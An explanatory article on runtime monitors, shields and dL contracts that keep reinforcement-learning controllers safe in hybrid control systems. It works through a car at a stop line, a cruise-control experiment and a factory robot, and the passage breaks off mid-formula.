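# Runtime monitoring of reinforcement-learning agents against hybrid contracts in Simulink-style control systems

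## Simulink models, learned controllers, contracts and runtime monitors

Runtime monitoring against a hybrid contract is a way to use a learned controller in a machine that could hurt someone or break something. The controller, called the agent, learns by reinforcement. During training it tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The result is usually a neural network, and engineers can't tell from its weights what it will do in situations that weren't in its training. So they leave the network unchanged and write a formula that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They prove that the machine stays safe as long as every action satisfies the formula, and add a small piece of code that checks each action while the machine runs.

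The monitored systems are hybrid, meaning they combine discrete steps with continuous change. For example, when a computer controls the accelerator and brakes of a car, it makes decisions at intervals while the car moves continuously. Engineers often model such systems in Simulink, a graphical modelling program from MathWorks, and much of the work on contracts for learned controllers starts from a Simulink model.

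### Simulink and the RL Agent block

A Simulink model consists of blocks and lines. Each block represents a set of equations, and each line carries a signal, a quantity that varies over time, from the block that computes it to the blocks that use it. MathWorks' *Simulink Models* compares continuous parts to an analogue speedometer, whose needle moves continuously with the wheels, and discrete parts to a digital one, which shows a new figure every second. A model with both kinds of part is hybrid.

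MathWorks' *Sample Time in Systems and Subsystems* uses a cruise control as its example. One block holds the driver's set speed. The model subtracts the car's actual speed from this, and a discrete controller turns the difference into an input for the car. A block of car dynamics, which contains an integrator, turns that input into a new speed, which feeds back into the subtraction. When Simulink simulates a model like this, it picks small time steps to suit the continuous part but never steps past the next moment at which a discrete block has to run.

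The modeller uses an RL Agent block to put a learned controller into such a loop. According to MathWorks' *RL Agent* reference page, the block receives an observation, a reward and a signal that ends the training episode, and outputs an action. In the page's example, the agent balances a pendulum by applying a torque, using an observation derived from the angle and angular velocity. MathWorks' *Create Custom Simulink Environments* treats everything outside the block as the agent's environment, or plant. Optional ports let the block receive an action chosen elsewhere, for instance by a human expert.

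The agent's block runs once every T_S seconds of simulated time, where T_S is the sample time listed in MathWorks' *rlPGAgentOptions*, and the last action stays in force between runs. In a July 2025 forum thread, *The problem of agent decision frequency during reinforcement learning assessment*, a user who suspected that an agent had only one action was told that a long sample time can make an agent look stuck.

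The block alone doesn't ensure that actions are safe. For some agents with continuous actions, it doesn't even enforce the modeller's declared action limits, and MathWorks tells users to enforce them in the environment.

### Why testing is not enough

Simulating an agent many times can increase confidence in it but cannot cover every situation, because positions and speeds are real numbers and each simulation follows only one path through infinitely many situations. Ten thousand random runs without a crash are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate of about one in 3,300 runs, and that figure assumes that real use resembles the tests. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none.

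Penalizing unsafe actions during training doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned may choose an unsafe action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such agents as successful in many domains but susceptible to occasional catastrophic failures.

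The sample time adds another difficulty, because an action can make a violation unavoidable before the agent's next decision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stop line 20 m ahead. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its agent decides once a second. If the agent accelerates at 2 m/s², the car is still 9 m short of the line at the next sample, so a check of its position finds nothing wrong. But it's now doing 12 m/s and needs 14.4 m to stop. Even under full braking, it crosses the line at more than 7 m/s. If the agent had braked or held its speed a second earlier, the car could still have stopped in time.

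Events can also fall between samples. The April 2026 forum question *Reinforcement Learning Agent continuous vs discrete sample time conflict with Stop Simulation* describes a simulated parafoil whose agent acted every five seconds. If the parafoil landed at 112 seconds, the agent's last reading was from 110, so it missed the reward for landing. This affected only the training signal, but a safety check run at the same five-second intervals would also have missed a collision at 112 seconds.

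### Reading a hybrid program

A proof about every situation at once needs a notation with an exact meaning. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is such a notation, and KeYmaera X is the interactive theorem prover for it. dL describes a hybrid system as a hybrid program, which looks like ordinary code except that it may contain differential equations and open choices. Here is the car with the stop line:

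```
( ( ?safe(A); a := A   ∪   a := −b );
  t := 0;
  { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T_S } )*
```

The program either tests that accelerating at A is safe and then sets the acceleration a to A, or brakes by setting a to −b. It then sets the clock t to zero and lets the position x change at rate v, the speed v at rate a and the clock at rate 1. This can continue for any length of time, provided that the speed never drops below zero and the clock never passes T_S. The program repeats all of these steps any number of times.

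The program uses all six constructs in the grammar that Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out:

- An assignment, `a := A`, changes a value in an instant.
- A test, `?Q`, changes nothing. If Q is false at that point, the run is void and drops out of consideration.
- A choice, `∪`, takes either side, with no rule about which.
- A semicolon means "and then".
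- A differential equation with a domain, `{x′ = … & Q}`, runs for any length of time, including none, but only while Q is true.
- A star means any number of repetitions, including none.

The program is useful for learned controllers because it leaves open when the car accelerates and when it brakes, except that the car may accelerate only when the test allows it. A proof about the program therefore covers every agent that chooses only among the permitted options, regardless of its network's internals.

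A safety claim in dL has the form

```
precondition → [program] postcondition
```

and it means: if the precondition is true at the start, then after every run of the program the postcondition is true. For the car, with the stop line at position m, the claim is

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  →  [program]  x ≤ m
```

"After every run" includes the time between samples, because the differential equation may stop at any moment, which makes every such moment the end of some run. Platzer (2025) makes this point about most hybrid programs in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*. The formula therefore covers the car 0.3 seconds after a decision as well as at the decision itself.

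Whether a contract holds depends heavily on its precondition, which is easy to get wrong. Platzer shows this with a bouncing ball. The seemingly obvious claim that a ball starting at height H never rises above H is false as a dL formula unless the precondition also says, among other things, that the ball starts at rest, because a ball thrown upwards from H goes higher.

### The invariant

Proofs in dL take a program apart. To show that a choice is safe, one shows that each side is safe. For a simple differential equation, one substitutes its solution and shows that the property holds at every time t ≥ 0. Platzer works through a car that makes just one decision, and under braking the claim comes down to ordinary algebra:

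```
for all t ≥ 0:   x + v·t − (b/2)·t² ≤ m
```

The left side peaks at t = v/b, when the car comes to rest, and its value there is x + v²/(2b). So the claim holds exactly when v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is the last part of the precondition above. In plain words, the braking distance fits into the distance that remains. (Most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down in this way. dL has other rules for those.)

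A loop can run for an unlimited number of rounds, so nobody can check them one at a time. A proof can instead use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. For the car, the invariant can be v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The precondition includes it, and braking preserves it because both sides then shrink at the same rate, 2bv. It implies the postcondition because v² is never negative, so m − x can't be negative either.

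That leaves acceleration, and here the test comes in. After T_S seconds at acceleration A the car has speed v + A·T_S and has covered v·T_S + A·T_S²/2. Putting these values into the invariant gives the condition that the program abbreviates as safe(A):

```
v² + (A + b)(A·T_S² + 2·v·T_S) ≤ 2b(m − x)
```

This is the invariant evaluated one sample time ahead. For the car at 10 m/s and 20 m from the line, the right side is 200. With A = 2, the left side is 254, so the test fails.

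### Contracts

A hybrid contract records this kind of knowledge for one component of a system as two dL formulas. One gives what the component may assume about its inputs, and the other gives what it guarantees about its outputs and how they change over time. The agent in the car may assume that the invariant holds whenever it has to decide, and it guarantees an acceleration a that satisfies the inequality above, with a in place of A. A car that comes to rest before the next sample needs a separate case. If the stop line were the rear bumper of another car, the guarantee would also have to allow for the worst-case reaction, which is the most harmful thing the other driver could do before the agent's next decision.

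Researchers first used contracts to keep proofs small. In the Simulink project behind the University of Münster's *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL*, they verify a large model by replacing the internals of a component with its contract. This replacement is almost unavoidable for a learned component, which has no readable internals to verify. The proof then covers only agents that keep to the contract, and training doesn't ensure that they do. In *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language*, Adelt, Farrell and colleagues (2025) use the same contract both as the assumption in the proof and as the rule to enforce at runtime.

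Adelt and colleagues describe writing a dL contract as slow work that requires experts, and they provide templates that let an engineer state the requirement in restricted everyday language and derive the contract from it.

### Monitors that report and monitors that intervene

A runtime monitor is code that checks a condition while the system or its simulation runs. For the car, the monitor is a line or two of code that reads x, v and the proposed acceleration, then compares the two sides of the inequality.

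How the system responds to a failed check is a separate design decision. If the monitor only reports failures, it writes "254 > 200" into a log and the car still crosses the line. This is useful in simulation, where engineers can use the log to find situations the agent handles badly, but it gives no protection on the road. The timing of the alarm depends on what the monitor checks. Many classical monitors check only the behaviour so far and raise the alarm once it starts to violate the specification. Könighofer and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that this may be too late for a learning system. For example, a monitor that compared the car's position with the stop line would raise the alarm only when the car reached the line.

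A shield is a monitor that also prevents or corrects unsafe actions. It can work both during and after training, and it should leave safe actions alone. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the check inside a shield as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if action a is verified as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A crude check can therefore still be sound, though it leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from.

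Correcting an action requires a safe alternative. Krasowski and colleagues therefore define an action as verified only if every state it can lead to also offers a verified action, so a system that starts in a safe state always has one available. In the car example the fallback is full braking, which always satisfies the contract because setting a = −b makes the factor (a + b) zero and reduces the inequality to the invariant. Where no safe action exists, no shield can exist either, and Könighofer and colleagues describe lowering the safety requirement as the practical solution. They also stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to the model behind it. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the guarantee calculated above no longer holds.

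### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they constrain the agent's action. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Replacement lets it choose any action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Projection does the same, but the substitute is the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

Suppose the car's agent has four accelerations to choose from, and that at 10 m/s and 20 m from the line its network assigns them these probabilities:

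| Acceleration (m/s²) | Left side of the inequality (limit 200) | Safe action? | Agent's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 100 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 154 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 200 | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| +2 | 254 | no | 0.5 | 0 |

With masking, the shield sets the probability of +2 to zero and rescales the others to sum to one before the agent samples an action, so the agent never chooses +2. With replacement and projection, the agent may well propose +2, and the shield then substitutes another action. Replacement applies the fallback action, −5, or picks one of the three safe actions at random. Projection applies 0, the safe value closest to +2.

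Projection interferes least, but it leaves full braking as the only safe next action, because after a second at constant speed the car is 10 m from the line and needs exactly 10 m to stop. The fallback action leaves more room, with the car 12.5 m away at 5 m/s, so +2 passes the check again. If the agent takes +2, full braking is again the only safe next action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of shields that step in only at the last moment. The system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish its task, without breaking a safety rule.

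The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Replacement can work with a check of one proposed action and one known fallback, which matters when the decision is due in milliseconds. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem and needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but not for actions such as "turn left" and "open the valve". Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, or a large part of it, before the agent chooses. With four options, this takes four checks. A continuous range is harder, and the version that Krasowski and colleagues propose works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range. In the car, the safe accelerations run from −5 to 0 out of a range from −5 to +2, so the centres differ and the designer would have to exclude some safe actions to use the method.

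If the shield is active during training, it affects what the agent learns. When the agent proposes +2 and the shield makes the car brake instead, the reward that follows results from braking, and an agent that attributes it to +2 learns something false. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose. Krasowski and colleagues are more cautious, because some learning algorithms are designed to learn only from actions that their current policy produced.

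They also compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest, performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and subtracting some reward each time the shield intervened improved the results further. Both tasks were small stabilisation problems, so the ranking may not hold for a task such as a robot crossing a factory floor. Still, the results suggest that swapping in a known safe action need not reduce performance much.

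## Cruise control with a monitor derived from a proof

The inequality for the car at the stop line came from a few lines of algebra done by hand. In larger systems it is easy to make mistakes this way, and even a correct inequality protects the car only if its engine and brakes behave as the differential equations describe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses both problems. It starts from a hybrid program with a finished safety proof and uses the theorem prover to derive the arithmetic that a monitor has to evaluate. One monitor checks the controller's action, and another checks whether the world then changed as the program allows.

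Two years later, Fulton and Platzer applied both monitors to a learning agent in a simulated cruise control. Their rules for the agent use the same calculation as the stop line. The calculation is easiest to understand with a car and a stationary obstacle.

### The gap a car needs before it may accelerate

Divided by 2b, the stop-line inequality reads in metres and gives the gap to the obstacle that the car needs before it may accelerate at A:

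```
gap  ≥  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·T_S²/2 + v·T_S)
```

The right side adds the distance driven before the next decision, v·T_S + A·T_S²/2, to the braking distance from the new speed, (v + A·T_S)²/(2b). The term v²/(2b) is the distance the car needs if it brakes now, and the rest is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates for one sample first.

At 10 m/s, with A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², braking alone takes 10 m. If the agent decides every 0.1 s, accelerating requires 10 + 1.4 × 1.01, or about 11.4 m. At 0.5 s it requires 10 + 1.4 × 5.25 = 17.35 m. An agent that can choose any acceleration a between −5 and 2 gets its limit from the same formula, with a in place of A. The last column of this table gives that limit for a car 15 m from the obstacle:

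| Sample time | Gap needed to accelerate at 2 m/s² | Highest safe acceleration at a gap of 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11.4 m | 2 m/s² (all the car has) |
| 0.5 s | 17.35 m | 0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 25.4 m | −2.2 m/s² |

So at the same speed and position, the agent that samples fastest may take any action, a slower-sampling one may at most hold its speed, and the slowest-sampling one must brake. For every acceleration above −b, the required gap grows with the sample time. Slower sampling can therefore remove actions from the safe set but never add any. Full braking always stays in the set.

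The sample time in the program is an upper limit. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a controller may run more often than its model assumes, but not less often. If the monitor was built for 0.5 s and the agent's computer takes 0.7 s to make a decision, the proof does not apply.

### Turning the proof into arithmetic

A useful monitor has to examine the step from one state to the next. The safety condition itself would be the easiest thing to monitor, but by the time it fails the car has hit the obstacle. Monitoring the invariant (the braking distance fits into the gap) is also too late, as Mitsch and Platzer explain. The proof shows that the controller preserves the invariant, but not that it can restore the invariant once it is false.

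For this, dL has a second operator. Where `[program] P` covers every run, `⟨program⟩ P` means that P is true after at least one run of the program. Write x, v, a and t for the values before a step and x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the values after it. Then the formula

```
⟨program⟩ ( x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ )
```

is true exactly when some run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones. In principle this is already a perfect monitor. In practice the car's computer can't evaluate it quickly, because it contains a loop, open choices and a differential equation.

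KeYmaera X simplifies it by trying to prove it. The attempt has to fail, since the formula isn't true of every pair of states (no run moves the car 100 m in a tenth of a second). But each proof step removes a piece of the program:

1. The loop goes, because the monitor will run again in every round and needs to cover only one.
2. The choice between accelerating and braking becomes an "or".
3. The test in front of accelerating becomes an ordinary condition.
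4. The solution of the differential equation replaces the equation, with the clock reading t⁺ as the elapsed time.
5. The prover strikes out whatever is true for all values.

Only an arithmetic formula relating old and new values remains. The prover can't decide it in advance because its truth depends on measurements, so the monitor fills those in while the car drives. If the formula is true, the proof is complete for that one step. Eliminating quantifiers can take doubly exponential time, but this is done beforehand, and checking the finished formula takes only time proportional to its length.

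### Checking the action and checking the motion

For the car, the controller monitor comes out roughly as follows, with `room` standing for the right-hand side of the gap condition and m for the obstacle's position:

```
x⁺ = x  ∧  v⁺ = v  ∧  ( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ m − x ≥ room) )
```

The controller may brake, or accelerate if there is room, but it can't directly set the car's position or speed. The monitor checks the agent's chosen command against these rules before it reaches the engine or brakes. If the check fails, the system discards the command and brakes instead. The discarded command has had no physical effect, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives this as the condition under which a fallback can recover from a violation.

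The model monitor runs one sample later and adds the motion:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T_S  ∧  v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺  ∧  x⁺ = x + v·t⁺ + a⁺·t⁺²/2  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
```

Suppose the car is commanded to brake at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s. After half a second, it should be doing 7.5 m/s and have covered 4.375 m. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the sensors measure 8.5 m/s and 4.625 m, and the monitor returns false. The monitor detects this fault only after the car has moved, whereas a command can be rejected before it takes effect.

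The two monitors therefore provide different guarantees. Mitsch and Platzer prove that every sampled state is safe if the car starts in a state that satisfies the precondition and the model monitor is true at every step. Their theorem for the controller monitor also requires the invariant to hold at the moment of the decision, which the model monitor is meant to establish. On its own, the controller monitor would still accept commands after a skid that had already used up the braking distance.

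A simulated water tank whose controller runs every two seconds illustrates how the two monitors divide the work. At 4 s the controller commanded an inflow that would have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor replaced the command with draining. Between 12 s and 14 s, a disturbance added a little water to an acceptable flow. The controller monitor detected no violation, but the model monitor detected the discrepancy at 14 s. Draining still prevented an overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

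Engineers who don't want to depend on that can use a third type of monitor, the prediction monitor. Before each action, it checks whether the next state would be safe even if the motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer state that some bound is necessary because no fallback can protect against unlimited deviation between two samples.

Readings from real sensors would also violate the exact equations above at almost every step, so Mitsch and Platzer build sensor error, clock drift and disturbance into the model before deriving the monitor. The monitor quickly reveals a poor model. For example, Platzer notes that if a proof assumes a ball loses no speed when it bounces, the monitor derived from that proof is false for any real ball.

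The method is practical for systems of modest size. KeYmaera X automatically derived a controller monitor with 78 operators for an earlier cruise-control model in 3.3 seconds. Deriving the model monitor for the same system in an older prover took manual proof steps, and the result had 1,111 operators, which is still very little for a computer to evaluate. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied ModelPlex to a published safety model for self-driving cars. Engineers can also start from a Simulink model and its contracts, as was done for the factory robot.

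### Justified speculative control

A proof about a hybrid program settles which actions are safe and leaves open which are useful. A car that brakes at every opportunity satisfies the program above and never arrives. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, let a learning agent make the choice that the proof leaves open. They call their algorithm justified speculative control and describe it as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning. Each step runs as follows:

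1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If it returns true, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If it returns false, the agent chooses among all actions.
4. The environment responds, and the agent learns from the result.

While the model fits the observations, the agent can choose only actions the model allows, which is masking. After a mismatch, it can choose any action. This is the speculation, which Fulton and Platzer consider justified because the model that ruled out the other actions has just turned out to be wrong.

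Their main theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches during learning is safe if three premises hold. First, KeYmaera X has proved that every run of the program from the precondition is safe. Second, learning starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. Third, the environment is "accurately modelled", meaning that whenever the program allows an action in a state, the environment responds in a way that the differential equations permit. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm because it depends only on the set of actions the agent can choose from, and it extends to the finished policy if the designer supplies a safe fallback.

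The theorem's premises are demanding. The agent has to observe the whole state, which rules out a car that must infer the gap from a camera image. The model has to be accurate for all states and all permitted actions, including those that never come up in training. If no action passes the controller monitor, the formal learning process stops. The model monitor must also never raise false alarms, but ModelPlex can produce monitors that do. When these premises hold, the model monitor never returns false, so the agent never speculates. The theorem therefore covers the masking but not the speculation.

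Whether to use the monitors during training is a separate choice. Platzer argues that they let the agent learn at once that an action was bad, without having to trace a later crash back to it. The agent also trains under the conditions it will meet in use. But it may come to rely on the monitor, and it learns nothing about behaviour outside the safe set.

### What happened in the cruise-control experiment

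Fulton and Platzer simulated a car that follows another. The state consists of the gap and the relative speed, and the agent has three actions, which make the follower drop back, close in or hold its relative speed. Dropping back is always allowed. Closing in is allowed only if the follower could still avoid contact by dropping back one sample later. This condition follows from the same algebra as the one for the stationary obstacle. Holding is allowed only when both cars have the same speed.

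The model assumes that the follower alone determines the relative acceleration. This is accurate when the lead car drives at constant speed. Hard braking by the lead car, the main danger in real traffic, would count as a mismatch.

The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each (rounded) state. Fulton and Platzer trained it with and without the monitors, then ran each learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. There were 12,848 of these. A run could end in a crash, with the follower losing the lead car, or in steady following:

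| Training steps | Monitors | Crash | Falls behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | yes | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | no | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | yes | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | no | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | no | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The most important result is that the monitored agent never crashed, as the theorem predicts. But in Fulton and Platzer's data it fell behind the lead car more than five times as often as the unmonitored agent, although their text says it fell behind less often. After 100,000 steps, it followed the lead car steadily from under 4 per cent of the starting states, compared with 0.6 per cent for the unmonitored agent. In most of the cases where monitoring avoided a crash, the agent lost the lead car instead. Among the runs that didn't crash, the steady share was about the same for both agents,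 at 3.7 per cent with the monitor and 3.1 per cent without it.

Neither agent had learned to drive well, possibly because the training was short. The table has more than 38,000 entries, one for each of three actions in 12,848 states, so if a training step is a single action, 1,000 steps can reach fewer than 3 per cent of the entries. Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary and report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The results support the claim that the monitor prevents crashes from the start of training, but they are weak evidence that it makes learning more efficient.

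In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer deliberately violated the model by having the simulator move the follower 2 units closer to the lead car with a probability of 5 per cent. No differential equation in the model accounts for this jump. After the three lengths of training, the monitored agent's policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states, while the unmonitored agent's policies crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of the monitored agent's crashes to the injected jumps.

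They also tried a variant in which the agent, while speculating, earns reward for bringing the observed motion back into line with the model. The monitor only returns true or false, so they based a graded reward on how far the observation lies from what the model allows. At the 5 per cent jump rate, the variant crashed from 2 starting states and the original from 3. The counts were 16 and 18 at 25 per cent, and 34 and 41 at 50 per cent. The variant crashed from fewer states at all three rates, but differences this small could easily be chance.

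### Should the agent explore after a mismatch?

The experiment can't show that speculation kept crash counts low when the model was broken, because it has no comparison with an agent that falls back whenever the model monitor returns false, the kind of fallback that Mitsch and Platzer prescribe. Masking may well account for nearly all of the result, since the jumps were isolated. After a jump, the agent typically had one free decision before the next ordinary step satisfied the model monitor and the mask returned.

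The case for speculation is stronger in principle. Platzer's slides for the talk *Safe AI for CPS* show a vehicle whose model predicts a safe path past an obstacle, but in reality the same action ends in a crash. Once the model is wrong, its list of safe actions is no longer reliable. Restricting the agent to that list could force it into the obstacle, when an action outside the list, such as a swerve, might prevent the crash.

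But losing the proof that braking is safe is not a reason to accelerate. Suppose worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² where the model assumes 5, and the car is 18 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s with a sample time of 0.5 s. Accelerating requires 17.35 m, so the controller monitor allows it. The model monitor also returns true, because the car accelerates as modelled and comparing observed steps with the model can't reveal bad brakes before the car brakes. At the next decision, the controller monitor allows only full braking. Half a second later, the car is doing 9.5 m/s instead of the predicted 8.5, the model monitor returns false, and the obstacle is 7.6 m away.

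A collision is now unavoidable. If the car keeps braking, it hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. If the agent, now free to accelerate, does so for one sample and then brakes, the car hits at 9.7 m/s. Braking is still the best available action, although the proof that it is safe no longer applies. Swerving might be better if the car can steer, but there is no reason to expect an agent that has never practised it to get it right with 7.6 m to go, since reinforcement learning improves through repeated trials and the agent has only one.

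Speculation also changes the effect of a false alarm. If the system brakes on a mismatch, a false alarm slows the car unnecessarily. Under justified speculative control, a false alarm removes the mask while the model is still right, which lets the agent choose actions that the proof excludes.

The model monitor can also return true after an earlier mismatch has broken the invariant. If a jump leaves the car 9 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it can no longer stop within the gap. Its next step may still follow the differential equations, in which case the model monitor returns true again even though the invariant is false and the guarantee for the controller monitor no longer holds.

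*Safe AI for CPS*, an overview by Fulton and Platzer, acknowledges in a footnote that safety is no longer guaranteed when the system deviates from the model, unless the deviations are bounded. It also gives a model with such a bound, in which an unknown disturbance adds to or subtracts from the car's acceleration. If the disturbance can reach 2 m/s², the proof has to assume that the engine delivers 4 m/s² and the brakes 3 m/s². At 10 m/s with a sample time of 0.5 s, the car may then accelerate only if it has at least 29.5 m of free road ahead. The car with the worn brakes would have had to brake at 18 m, and it would have stopped after 16.7 m. The drawback is that the car also drives more cautiously when its brakes are good.

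The argument for speculation is much stronger in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and the agent can practise recovering from one thousands of times. In his 2019 overview, Platzer recommends using a simulated training environment for exploration outside the known safe actions. On a real road, braking is the better default after a mismatch, unless someone has shown that another response works.

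Fulton and Platzer have since moved away from unrestricted speculation. *Safe AI for CPS* describes an agent that carries several verified models, takes only actions that all of them allow, and drops a model when an observation contradicts it. With one model for good brakes and one for worn brakes, the car at 18 m would have braked first and learned which model was right from how quickly it slowed. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds model updates that change the differential equations, the controller and the proof together. The guarantee then holds despite a mismatch, provided that an accurate model is among the agent's candidates or can be reached through those updates.

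## A factory robot whose learned controller is replaced by a contract

Fulton and Platzer's method starts from a hybrid program that someone has already written and proved safe. In *Formal Verification of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems with the Interactive Theorem Prover*, Herber, Adelt and Liebrenz (2021) point out that methods for safe learning typically assume a formal model, which industrial designers often lack. Many companies that build machines do have a Simulink model, and the paper proposes generating the formal model from it, with a contract in place of the learned controller.

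Their test case is a robot that drives around a factory. It receives one goal after another, and its agent tries to reach each goal as fast as possible. Moving obstacles, which the researchers call opponents, share the floor. At each sample the agent receives distance measurements and chooses a velocity (a speed and a direction), which the robot keeps until the next sample. Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber (2021), in *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink*, prove that the robot does not collide with its opponents. Their method has four steps:

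1. Software translates the Simulink model into a hybrid program.
2. In that program, a contract takes the place of the agent.
3. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that the program is free of collisions.
4. Software derives a monitor from the contract, and the monitor enforces the contract while the agent acts.

### From the Simulink model to a hybrid program

Liebrenz, Herber and Glesner published the translation, called Simulink2dL, in 2018, before the group turned to learned controllers. Simulink2dL runs automatically and handles both discrete and continuous blocks. An integrator becomes a differential equation, a discrete block becomes an assignment that runs when the block's sample time has passed, and the whole simulation becomes a loop.

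The RL Agent block doesn't fit this scheme. In principle one could write out its neural network as a formula, but the formula would be enormous and would change with every training run. Adelt and colleagues therefore extended the translation so that a contract can represent the agent. With one opponent, and in slightly simplified notation, the robot's program looks like this:

```
( d := dist(p_r, p_a);
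  if (c ≥ T_S) { v_r := *;  ?contract(d, v_r);  c := 0 };
  v_a := *;  ?|v_a| ≤ V;
  { p_r′ = v_r,  p_a′ = v_a,  c′ = 1   &   c ≤ T_S } )*
```

The first line is the sensor. It stores the distance between the robot's position p_r and the opponent's position p_a in the variable d.

The second line is the agent. Nothing happens here until the clock c reaches the sample time. Then `v_r := *` gives the robot's velocity any value at all, and the test discards every run in which that value breaks the contract. What remains is every velocity that the contract permits. Finally, the line sets the clock back to zero. (The `if` is shorthand for a choice between two tests, one for each case.)

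The third line does the same for the opponent, which may pick any velocity up to a top speed V.

In the fourth line, the robot and the opponent move while the clock runs. The condition c ≤ T_S stops the motion when the sample time is up. No more time can pass until the agent has made its next choice, so no run of the program can skip a decision.

The motion may also stop early, as in the car's program. The loop then returns to the top, and the agent's line does nothing because its clock hasn't run out. But the opponent's line still runs, so the opponent can change its speed and direction at any moment, and any number of times, between two of the agent's decisions. A proof about this program covers all of those manoeuvres.

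Most of the program has nothing to do with robots. For another agent that decides at fixed intervals, an engineer would keep the structure and replace the contract, the other components and the equations of motion:

```
( other components;
  if (c ≥ T_S) { action := *;  ?contract(state, action);  c := 0 };
  { equations of motion,  c′ = 1   &   c ≤ T_S } )*
```

The cruise-control program in the previous section allowed the controller to decide early. Here the agent decides exactly every T_S seconds, as the RL Agent block does in a simulation. An agent that responds late needs a different program.

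### The robot's contract

In words, the agent may choose a velocity if the robot will stay more than a distance θ from the opponent until the next sample, even if the opponent heads straight for it at top speed. Otherwise the robot has to stop. Written with the distance d from the sensor, this becomes

```
v_r = 0   ∨   d − (|v_r| + V)·T_S > θ
```

The term (|v_r| + V)·T_S is the worst-case reaction, the most that the gap can shrink in one sample time if the two drive towards each other. Suppose that the opponent can reach 1 m/s, the robot can reach 2 m/s, the agent decides every 0.5 s and θ is 0.5 m. The contract then sets these limits:

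| Measured distance | Speeds the contract allows |
|---|---|
| 3 m | any |
| 2 m | below 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | below 1 m/s |
| 1.2 m | below 0.4 m/s |
| 1 m or less | only a stop |

A moving robot has to satisfy the inequality for each opponent. Since the opponents all have the same top speed here, the nearest one sets the limit. The researchers call θ the evasion distance because it leaves an opponent room to get out of the way.

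The option to stop also keeps the safety proof from holding vacuously. If the contract consisted of the inequality alone, no velocity would pass the test once an opponent came within 1 m, and every run that reached this situation would be discarded. KeYmaera X could then accept a proof of safety for a robot that had no permitted action left, because no run would continue to a later collision. Since v_r = 0 always satisfies the contract, the program can always continue, and the monitor has a fallback action.

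This stop takes no time because the program sets the velocity directly. A real robot that brakes from 2 m/s at 4 m/s² rolls another 0.5 m, which is equal to θ in the example. An engineer would have to increase θ by the braking distance or give the contract a braking term like the one in the car's inequality.

### Why the contract is sufficient

The system proof has to show that a contract checked only at the samples keeps the robot safe between them. One invariant that achieves this is

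```
v_r = 0   ∨   dist(p_r, p_a) − (|v_r| + V)·(T_S − c) > θ
```

It resembles the contract, except that it uses the current distance and only the time left until the next decision. If the robot starts at rest, the invariant is true at the start. Right after a decision the clock reads zero, and the invariant is the contract itself. While the two vehicles move, the distance can shrink at a rate of at most |v_r| + V, and the term subtracted from it shrinks at exactly that rate, so the left side of the inequality never falls. An opponent that changes course has no effect on the argument because the invariant contains only its top speed. The subtracted term is never negative, so the invariant always implies

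```
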